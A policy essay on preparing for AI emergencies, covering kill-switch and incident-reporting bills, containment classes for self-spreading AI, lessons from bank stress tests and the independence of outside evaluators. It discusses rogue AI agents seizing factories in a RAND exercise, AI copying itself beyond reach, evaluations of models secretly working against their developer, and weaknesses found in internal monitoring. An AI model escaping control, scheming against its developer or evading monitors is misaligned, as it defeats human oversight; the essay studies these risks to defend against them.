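Whoever has the power also needs options other than doing nothing or shutting the AI down completely. Suppose 200 hospitals face the manager's dilemma described earlier, with the same faulty scan-sorting agent and three radiologists each. If the agent stays on, it misplaces 1,000 urgent scans a day, and if the state orders it off in the morning, 4,000 urgent patients wait too long. Returning to an earlier version of the model could avoid both problems. The bill would require the secretary to consider this option when writing the rules, along with slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities.

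### What must a developer report, and how fast?

Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). It would give developers only seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*.

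Both limits are too long for an emergency. In RAND's scenario, the agents go from the first attack to taking over factories in a week, so a report on day 15 would come too late to help the response much. California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life is better, but it depends on the company recognising the danger.

A short deadline can also produce a report with little in it, because the company may not yet know what happened. The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services address this with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For AI, the early warning could be a phone call to say which model is involved, where it is running, whether the company can stop it and who will answer questions. Employees may need their own way to report an incident if managers hesitate to call, and Somani and colleagues recommend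 that governments set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers.

Companies also rehearse for emergencies, some of which differ from those the state prepares for. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios. A joint exercise with the government would better test whether the early warning reaches the right person.

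### When nobody can recall the system

A shutdown order works only if someone controls every copy of the model. Lawfare points out that policymakers may have no way to undo the release of a model's weights. The same is true when weights are stolen. In the second stage of the FlowGPT exercise, officials could still warn likely victims and strengthen their defences, but they could not take the model away from the criminals.

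An AI system that spreads by itself would be harder still. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the costly cases, he proposes three classes of containment:

| Class | What responders shut down | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One system, or at most one data centre | The developer or operator |
| 1 | Groups of data centres or parts of the network | Governments, often in several countries |
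| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | The highest political level, and only with very strong evidence |

Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so they make sense only if the alternative is worse. Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for the impossible cases, because by definition none would work. He recommends acting beforehand to make control recoverable, for example by installing physical switches that let people cut power to a site whatever its software does.

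He also argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. The hospital's fourth radiologist therefore helps the state as well as the patients. If all 200 hospitals had one, leaders could have the faulty agent switched off without making any urgent patient wait more than four hours, and would find it much easier to give the order.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, which caused RAND's players much of their difficulty. A minister who doesn't know whether the attacker is China or a rogue agent can't choose a class from the table. Class 1 measures work only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. That may not be true if copies are running on thousands of private computers, so an exercise should include a shutdown that fails.

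### Do exercises only confirm their designers' assumptions?

Sceptics can find support in RAND's own account. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control, and their second stage tells players that a rogue AI agent is responsible, so it is unsurprising that players then ask for better ways to fight one. The European scenario likewise gave the government a stake in the developer, so the conflict of interest was part of the design. Neither result is evidence that such a crisis is likely, and a government would be wrong to set its budget as if it were.

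The designers have less control over how people respond. For example, RAND's players disagreed about the role of civilians, though the scenario did not require them to. Officials can also check some findings outside the exercise, such as whether a law gives someone the power to withdraw a model or whether the telephone number works.

Designers could test their assumptions by giving several groups the same first stage, then making the culprit a rogue agent for some and a criminal gang or an ordinary software fault for others. If every group recommends shutting down AI systems before the scenarios diverge, the organisers will learn that officials are too ready to blame AI. RAND plans a related comparison in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, to see how much that helps.

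An exercise becomes a stress test when it has a pass mark. The ministry described earlier had to produce a list of affected hospitals within two hours. Across the 200 hospitals using it, the faulty agent misplaces 100 urgent scans an hour, so taking nine hours instead of two means 700 more. The ministry could also require the duty officer to reach, within 30 minutes, someone at the developer who can stop the model, and require an official with the legal power to order a shutdown to decide within an hour. Staff should make the calls for real, and the developer should switch off a test copy of the model, because discussion alone cannot show that the switch works.

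Someone from outside the ministry should time each step and judge the result, since the ministry has an interest in passing. Each failure needs a named person to fix it, a deadline and a public record of whether the fix is finished. Otherwise fixes can stall, as they did after Exercise Cygnus. The next test should begin with the steps that failed in the last one, much as CISA used its second exercise to try out a playbook based on the first.

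## What counts as passing, and what must follow a failure

In May 2009, ten large American banks failed a stress test. They had six months to find more capital, and the government stood ready to supply it if investors would not. The case for copying bank stress tests to AI draws on that success and rests on four premises:

1. The tested party holds a measurable reserve against harm, as a bank holds capital.
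2. The test predicts how a severe event would use up that reserve.
3. A party that fails has to repair the weakness.
4. The authority that announces a failure can contain the effects of the announcement.

All four were broadly true of the American banks in 2009, but each is harder to satisfy for AI.

### The American tests of 2009

By early 2009 the US government had spent months supporting banks, but investors still did not know how much more the banks would lose. On 10 February the Treasury announced that supervisors would test the 19 largest, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. The supervisors estimated that in a deeper recession these banks could lose about $600 billion in two years (Federal Reserve, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009). They projected a loss rate of 9.1% on the banks' loans, higher than in the worst years of the 1930s.

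To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with core capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. It also needed at least 4% in common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Ten banks missed the 4% requirement, but nearly all would have passed if the test had used only the 6% requirement.

The ten banks' shortfall, measured from the end of 2008, was $185 billion. By May they had covered about $110 billion of it, partly by selling assets and restructuring their capital. They still had to raise $75 billion, of which Bank of America needed $33.9 billion. Each bank had a month to submit a plan and until 9 November to carry it out.

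GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, describes what followed. Wells Fargo raised $8.6 billion and Morgan Stanley $8 billion the day after the results came out. Nine of the ten banks met the deadline without new public money, though Citigroup did so entirely by converting existing shares into common equity. The tenth, a car-finance company called GMAC, received $3.8 billion from the Treasury in December.

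Congress had authorised $700 billion for rescues the previous autumn, and the Treasury had set up a programme to invest in any tested bank that could not raise enough privately. The Treasury closed the programme in November without investing in any bank, because GMAC's money came from a separate fund for the car industry. Even so, Barr notes that 18 of the 19 banks had already taken public capital, just under $190 billion in total.

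### Why public money made a hard test possible

A supervisor who finds a shortfall in a bank's finances and cannot cover it may start a panic. In *Stress Testing During Times of War*, Columbia law professor Kathryn Judge (2020) argues that supervisors in this position will hesitate to look for bad news, let alone publish it. American supervisors could risk looking because the Treasury had the money to deal with whatever they found. In her essay for people who test AI, published in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge calls that money critical to the rigour of the exercise.

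She contrasts this with Europe's test of July 2010, which covered 91 banks in 20 countries. The European authorities had no comparable fund. Only seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, and markets hardly reacted. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses.

The Federal Reserve's stress test of June 2020 also fits the argument. The Federal Reserve published each bank's results under a scenario written before the Covid-19 pandemic, but only the banks' combined results under its pandemic scenarios. Judge criticised this approach in *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) and suggested that temporary government backstops may be critical to testing in a crisis.

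A few cases cannot settle the matter, especially as the European test differed in other ways. It relied heavily on national supervisors, for example, who had reasons to protect their own banks. Judge's explanation is still convincing because it requires only that officials avoid causing a disaster they cannot stop.

### Did the results tell investors anything?

Economists have tried to answer this with event studies, which compare how a share price moves around an announcement with how it would be expected to move without one. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger gaps than expected did worse when the results came out.

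The weak point is the word "expected", since nobody had asked investors for their estimates. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) inferred them from share prices in late February, when the government published the terms of its backstop and said it would not use the results to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks that later failed the test rose on that news. They rose again on the results, probably because the gaps were smaller than investors had feared. The study is good evidence that the test was informative, but the February rise suggests that the promise of support mattered too.

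Broader market movements are weaker evidence. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* reports that an index of American financial shares rose by almost 20% in the six months after the results, but the whole American stock market also rose strongly. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that the results of the Federal Reserve's later tests still gave investors information, while Heitz and Wheeler describe the wider research on American and European tests as mixed.

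### Why it is hard to show that stress tests prevent crises

An event study covers only a few days. To show that stress tests prevent crises, researchers would have to know how many crises would have happened without them, and severe banking crises are too rare for that. Suppose a crisis on the scale of 2008 happens once every 30 years on average, and stress tests make no difference. The chance of having none in the 17 years from 2009 to 2026 would still be 56%.

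Large American banks have raised their capital ratios from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the crisis, and Barr gives the tests part of the credit. But other reforms came in the same years, including higher minimum capital requirements, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase the tests caused.

Weaknesses that a stress test missed are easier to identify. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that stood behind much of the American mortgage market, did well in mandatory stress tests from 2002 until the government had to take them over in 2008. According to Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*, their supervisor had never updated its model, although mortgage lending had changed a great deal. He adds that Silicon Valley Bank would have broken an international standard on interest-rate risk that American regulators never adopted, so a simple rule can sometimes reveal a weakness that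 a stress test misses.

A decade without an AI catastrophe would not show that the stress tests worked. Better evidence would be a list of previously unknown weaknesses that the tests found and someone then repaired.

### What could stand in for capital?

Capital is a convenient reserve because it can absorb any kind of loss and an auditor can check how much of it a bank has. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes three substitutes for models that developers use internally. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

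compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. The next measure is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight given to testers who are independent and have more access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as one hour, while an hour with ordinary customer access counts as 0.2. The last measure is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A developer with poor results would have to do more testing, undergo more audits or accept tighter limits on the model.

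These measures could help a regulator decide how much protection a model needs, but none of them is a reserve that can absorb the damage from an accident. For example, a developer cannot draw on the 10,000 hours that experts have spent attacking its model to cover a loss. Mehta compares the compute measure to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital the bank needs, and says that "AI capital" would be harder to verify than financial capital.

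Time comes closer to being a reserve. A developer or a user can survive a failure if it can respond before the harm passes a limit set in advance:

margin = hours until the harm passes the limit − hours needed to respond

The developer in the earlier misuse example had half an hour after its filters failed but needed two hours, so its margin was minus an hour and a half. An automatic brake on new accounts would give it five hours and raise the margin to plus three hours. For the hospital that relies on an agency to send help, the margin is one hour with three radiologists on duty and minus two hours and 20 minutes with two.

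A margin of this kind, unlike capital, covers only one sort of harm. A developer that can block a criminal in minutes may still take days to notice a theft, and blocking the criminal quickly does not make up for that delay. An AI stress test therefore needs several pass marks, and the tested party has to meet all of them. The table gives an example of each, with invented targets.

| Pass mark | How to measure it | How to game it | How to prevent that |
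|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: detect and stop a harmful use within two hours | Testers pose as criminals and time the response | Warn the response team which day to watch | An outsider picks the date and the method |
| Developer: three independent safeguards | Send the same 1,000 attacks through all three | Count three filters built on one model as three safeguards | Count the attacks that get past all of them |
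| Developer: withdraw a model within an hour | Switch off a test copy everywhere it runs | Leave out copies on partners' computers | Start from a full list of places where the model runs |
| User: work by hand for 72 hours | Switch the agent off on a busy Monday | Hire extra staff for the week of the test | Use the normal rota |
| User: switch provider within a day | Move real work to the backup | Stop the clock when the backup is connected | Stop it when the work meets the usual standard |

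Independence needs the most care, because counting safeguards can be badly misleading. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks. If they fail independently, about one attack will get past all three, but if they share a blind spot, all 100 will get through.

Banks have tried similar tricks. In the late 2010s, Barr says, some bought cheap financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession approached. A hospital that hires extra radiologists for the week of its test does much the same thing.

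### How well can a test predict the harm?

The bank test can be partly checked against what happened in 2009. GAO found that unemployment reached 10.0% in the last quarter, slightly above the 9.7% in the scenario, but house prices had fallen by only about 2% from a year earlier, compared with 21% in the scenario. Total losses were generally less than half the two-year projection, but this does not show that the models were too pessimistic, because the full recession in the scenario did not occur. At GMAC, however, losses in several categories exceeded the two-year estimate within the first year.

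AI testers can time a response directly in a drill, which is an advantage over projecting losses with a model, but they still have to assume how fast the harm grows. In the misuse example, the developer's automatic brake leaves a margin of three hours if criminals obtain 100 harmful answers an hour, and no margin if they obtain 250. The result should therefore include by what factor the actual rate can exceed the assumed one before a pass becomes a failure, which is 2.5 here.

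### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a regulator tests 100 hospitals, ten of which could not cope without their AI. Eight of those ten fail the test, but so do nine of the other 90, perhaps because they were tested on an unusually bad day. More than half of the 17 hospitals that fail could therefore cope without their AI.

Whether this matters depends on what a failing hospital has to do. If each of the 17 has to put another radiologist on call, the false alarms waste some money, but the two missed hospitals are the greater worry, and a stricter pass mark might be worthwhile. If a failing hospital has to stop using its AI, nine false alarms are a serious problem. The regulator could test the 17 again before acting. If the errors in the second test are independent of those in the first, about six weak hospitals and one sound one will fail twice, but the regulator will then have missed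 about four weak hospitals instead of two. A single failure should therefore lead to cheap repairs, and drastic measures should usually wait for a second failure unless the possible harm is too great to delay.

Pass marks can also change over time. Feldberg warns that tests become less rigorous in calm periods, as memories of the last crisis fade and the tested companies gain influence. In 2018, Congress and regulators greatly reduced the number of banks that had to take the test. Mehta would tighten AI requirements when capabilities advance unusually fast and relax them when progress slows. The tightening makes sense, but slower progress does not make existing dangerous models any safer.

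### What should follow a failure?

| Consequence | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | A fault in a new model | Does nothing about models already in use |
| Limit deployment | A risk that comes from certain users or uses, such as agents with access to payments | Someone has to check that the limits hold |
| Add safeguards | A gap with a known repair | The new safeguard may share the old one's blind spot |
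| Require insurance or reserves | Harm that money can compensate | Pays after the damage |
| Publish the result and do nothing else | Customers who can easily switch | Customers may have nowhere to go |

In 2009 the banks had to raise the money as well as have their results published. Supporters of publication alone can cite its low cost and investors' reaction to those results, but Judge thinks the obligation to raise money was essential, because each bank's weakness hurt others and no bank had enough reason to fix it for their sake. A developer likewise has too little reason to protect a model whose theft would mostly harm strangers.

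Insurance could give developers a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend $200 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk. An insurer that had to cover all the damage would charge at least $500 million a year, and could waive most of that if the developer had the safeguard.

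Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays, and that insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, recommends a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, which would ideally own it jointly. A company could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Stress test results would be a good basis for setting premiums. But the insurer might be unable to pay a $500 billion claim either, so companies should have to make repairs as well as buy insurance.

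The most useful default after a failure is probably an immediate limit and a deadline for repair. The developer that took two hours to block criminals could be required to cap new accounts immediately and install its automatic brake within 30 days. If it failed again, it would lose the right to accept new customers until it passed. As with the limits on banks' dividends, the pressure would grow without anyone having to decide on a shutdown.

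Some weaknesses do not appear in numerical results. Until 2020 the Federal Reserve could block a bank's payouts to shareholders because the bank planned badly, even if it had enough capital. Banks complained that this was subjective, and the Fed moved such judgements into ordinary supervision. An AI regulator would need a similar power over a developer that meets every time limit but whose managers ignore warnings.

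### Who can contain the bad news?

If a regulator announces that the scan-sorting agent used by 200 hospitals is unsafe, the hospitals may all switch it off on the same morning and cause the long waits described earlier. A regulator that foresees this has the same reason as Europe's bank supervisors to set an easy test or delay the announcement.

Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can supply the system with large amounts of money, but a backstop for outages is possible. The developer could keep an earlier version of the model ready, rival suppliers could hold spare computing power, and the state could pay for radiologists on call. If a fourth radiologist on call cost each hospital £150,000 a year, an invented figure, the 200 hospitals would need £30 million a year. With these backstops in place, the regulator could announce a failure without causing those waits.

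Such a backstop is less flexible than the Treasury's fund, which could have gone to any of the 19 banks. Spare radiologists cannot help a bank whose fraud detection has failed, and no backstop can get back stolen model weights. Someone also has to arrange the spare capacity before the test, because hospitals cannot train radiologists in the weeks between a bad result and its publication.

### When no reserve is large enough

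Critics can object that no reserve could absorb the worst AI harms. A bank usually loses money over months, so supervisors can step in while some capital remains. For instructions that help someone make a biological weapon, the limit may be zero harmful answers, and then even the fastest response team would be too late. An AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's reach poses the same problem.

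This is a sound objection to counting a good response time as a pass for such harms. But a test can still show in advance that no safeguard or response would be adequate, which can justify preventing the activity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how this might work. Developers would first have to notify the government of large training runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities and the company's security. Eventually they might need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and laboratories for some high-risk biological experiments.

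Mistakes in a test matter more when the aim is prevention. A false alarm could block a valuable model, rather than just lead a hospital to add a radiologist, and a missed failure could cause irreversible harm. Forecasts of what a model will be able to do are also unreliable, as OpenAI found with Astra, so the developer should have to pass before training, during training and before release. For harms that people can stop and repair, such as a hospital outage, a ban would usually do more harm than it prevented, and a deadline for repairs is better.

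## Who should review the tests

A developer that fails a stress test may not fix the weakness unless someone else can confirm the failure and insist on a fix. Nobody yet has that job for frontier developers. Two disasters in American finance show how a reviewer can seem adequate for years and still miss the danger.

### What a reviewer needs

The developer in the misuse example took two hours to detect and block a criminal group. Whoever reviews that test needs five things:

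- independence, so that reporting a failure costs the reviewer nothing and the developer cannot choose the date
- technical skill, to notice that the filters and the monitoring run on similar models and may fail together
- access to the logs, the safeguards and the staff on duty
- the power to require repairs, such as an automatic brake on new accounts within 30 days
- the ability to keep secrets, including the trick that got past the filters.

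It is hard to have all five. The people who best understand a developer's safeguards usually work there, used to work there or might want to. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and later joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI, then went back to OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni discussed below, mentions both careers. Such moves spread scarce skills, but a reviewer who hopes for a job at the tested company has a reason to be lenient.

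Reviewers are also less independent if the developer can withdraw their access. Secrecy is necessary, but a company that decides what to keep secret can hide its failures as well as its safeguards. And staff may be less willing to admit a mistake to a reviewer who can fine their employer.

A company's own auditors have the best access but the least independence, and many developers do not promise even an internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they studied a score of zero for internal audit.

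### A supervisor weaker than the companies it supervised

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) ran the stress tests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed for 24 quarters in a row before the government had to rescue them in 2008. The Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into the two companies.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. House prices fell by 11% in OFHEO's scenario but by 18% in reality. The scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when the risk of default on a new mortgage is growing. OFHEO based its model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, four to five times as many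 borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

The researchers then calculated when better versions of the test would have shown losses above the legal minimum capital for these mortgages:

| Version of the test | First quarter with too little capital |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and scenario | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| Model updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
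| Updated model with more data, such as credit scores and local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 |
| The same model with the fall in house prices that actually happened | Third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO had good reasons not to change the model. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to run it, so every change required a slow public procedure. Congress voted on OFHEO's budget each year, and the companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. When OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 made some of its money conditional on replacing its director. OFHEO also could not set minimum capital standards, wind up a failed company or sue on its own behalf.

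There is strong evidence that the model was out of date, but only circumstantial evidence that politics kept it that way, since the publication rule might have been enough to do so. Independence would not have solved everything. Even the best version in the table gave only two years' warning, because the test ignored loans the companies had yet to make, and those made in 2006 and 2007 caused much of the damage. A bolder OFHEO would then have had to make the companies raise capital or lend less in a weakening housing market, which Frame and colleagues think might have made the crisis worse.

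### Paid by the companies they judged

Credit rating agencies had a simpler conflict of interest, because the banks that issued bonds backed by thousands of mortgages paid the agencies to grade them. A few large banks brought most of the business and could take it to another agency. The agencies also advised banks on how to build bonds that would earn the top grade. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so the grades had almost the force of law.

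The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported that the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

Letting the tested party choose its reviewer can make a wrong pass more likely, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a developer whose safeguards are too weak, and their errors are independent. The developer has a 20% chance of passing if it is assigned one auditor, but a 49% chance if it can hire all three and publish only the best result. If auditors also learn that lenient ones get more work, the 20% figure will rise.

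An AI auditor that helps a developer fix its model and then certifies the result would repeat the agencies' other mistake. The help may well make the model safer, but someone else should judge whether it did.

### Did independence make the later bank tests stronger?

Later bank tests may have done better because independent central banks ran them. The Federal Reserve funds itself, so Congress cannot threaten its budget as it did OFHEO's. In Europe, a committee of national supervisors coordinated the lenient test of 2010, but the ECB examined 130 banks in 2014 and found 25 short of capital. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank seems to fit this explanation too. In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed political pressure for lighter supervision.

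The argument has several weaknesses. In 2009 the Treasury, which answers to the president, announced the American test and helped to design it. The test also came during a crisis, when the public wanted banks treated harshly, and Judge offers a rival explanation, which is that public money stood behind it. Some of the national supervisors involved in Europe's weak test, such as the Bank of Spain, were central banks. The ECB had a motive besides independence, since it was about to become the banks' supervisor and would have taken the blame for any losses it missed. A central bank that reviews its own failure also has an interest in concluding that politicians should leave it alone.

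Independence also did not stop the Federal Reserve from assuming falling interest rates in its stress tests year after year. Independence probably helps most in calm years, when nobody else wants a hard test. A body that reviews AI stress tests could copy the useful features of a central bank without being one: a budget that does not depend on a yearly vote, a head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and public responsibility for what it misses.

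### The candidates for AI

| Reviewer | Independence | Skill | Access | Power to require repairs | Keeping secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes (UK, US) | Good from developers, weak from ministers | High on models | What developers agree to | None | Good |
| EU AI Office | Good from developers | Moderate, but it can appoint experts | Legal right to documents and models | Strong | Legal duty |
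| Sector regulators | Usually good | High on banks or hospitals, low on models | Legal right for the organisations they supervise, and a few suppliers | Strong over users, weak over developers | Long experience |
| Non-profit evaluators | Good on money, weaker on access | High | What developers agree to | None | By contract |
| Paid auditors | Weak if the company chooses them | Varies | By contract | None, but they can refuse approval | By contract |
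| Insurers | Mixed: they pay for mistakes but want customers | Low so far on AI | What the customer discloses | Can charge more or refuse cover | By contract |
| Rival companies | Weak | Very high | Usually the public product | None | Poor |

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are the obvious public reviewers of models. But neither was created with the legal power to demand a model or order a repair. When the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it told the centre to work through voluntary agreements with developers. Such agreements are enough for a model test that the developer welcomes, but they would not be enough for an unannounced drill before an important launch.

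The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were written for checking models and compliance, so it is unclear whether they would let the office time how quickly a developer's night shift responds in a stress test.

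Sector regulators are the best reviewers for AI-dependent organisations because they already know these organisations and can compel them to act. The FCA can order a financial firm to pay for a review by an outside specialist, and can choose the specialist. This avoids part of the rating agencies' conflict of interest, which is that the companies they rate choose and pay them. A bank regulator still has no general right to inspect the model behind a bank's AI, as the rules on critical third parties show.

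Non-profit evaluators such as METR have the technical skill, and METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. But they need permission to look. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would work within the company: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements are a real advance on testing a finished product from outside:

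- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- Apollo will have six people there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
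- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Refusing was to Goodfire's credit, but a company should not review a developer that might buy it. OpenAI's rules for the programme do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

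In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluator groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. For now, the groups are reviewing models and safeguards, and none has the task of checking whether the company could withdraw a product in an hour.

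Even a skilled evaluator may be unable to find out whether a weakness has been fixed. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in the summer of 2026 and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live system, but METR had not checked, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). After the two groups investigated the Hugging Face breach, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given them data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of their requests. A supervisor with legal powers could have demanded the rest of the data.

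Auditors and insurers get their access by contract. An insurer's advantage over an auditor is that it loses its own money, at least up to the policy limit, if it misses a weakness. It can also refuse to pay a customer who hid something important. But insurers have few past AI losses to learn from.

Rival AI developers have the skill to review each other's tests, and they can be frank. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones. But they tested models that were already public, and neither company is likely to let the other watch its security team. Nuclear regulators could let foreign colleagues into their countries' plants partly because they were not competing for customers.

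### Can staff speak freely to a reviewer?

Some failures are visible only to employees. For example, a reviewer who reads only a summary about "minor honesty issues" will not learn that someone softened the original finding. The tester who made the finding could quickly explain this to the reviewer, but may be afraid to.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

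OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. EconoTimes cites a later *Wall Street Journal* report that security staff had asked to see the researchers' personal phones, and had found that some of the researchers used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI regarded the messaging app as unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

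The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and that he tried to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to be removed, but it wasn't, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

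Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have reputations to defend. A company that guards model weights must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and self-deleting messages make an innocent explanation hard to check.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. They have seen the company's main technical contact with an outside reviewer lose his job, and they do not know which rule he broke. The letter says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is plausible, but the claim comes from the people with the strongest grievance, and no survey has measured the fear. The worry also predates this case. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies,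 according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

The terms of OpenAI's new programme only partly deal with this. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to NPR. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about a manager cannot make it privately. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz quotes another term that lets OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

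The law has a gap here too. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The EU AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, which is a better route for anyone it covers.

Random interviews would help, because they make it hard to tell who talked. Suppose five of a developer's 200 safety and security staff know that a finding was softened. A reviewer who privately interviews 40 people chosen at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five, and the developer cannot tell which of the 40 spoke up. The developer would also need written rules on what staff may tell a reviewer, which Korbak and colleagues ask for.

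American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator pays for the scheme but does not run it, because pilots would be less candid with the body that can take away their licences. An AI supervisor could likewise leave confidential interviews to a separate organisation.

### Three ways to organise the review

A state supervisor could test frontier developers as the Federal Reserve tests banks. Of the three possible reviewers, only a state supervisor can inspect a developer without its consent, compare all the developers under one scenario and stop a company that refuses to fix problems. The main objection is that the state is not neutral. It buys AI models, wants its own companies to win and may have funded the developer, as in the FlowGPT exercise. It also struggles to match developers' salaries. A levy on developers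 would pay for better staff and avoid the yearly budget vote that OFHEO faced. If 60 specialists cost $500,000 a year each, an invented figure, six developers sharing the bill equally would each pay $5 million a year.

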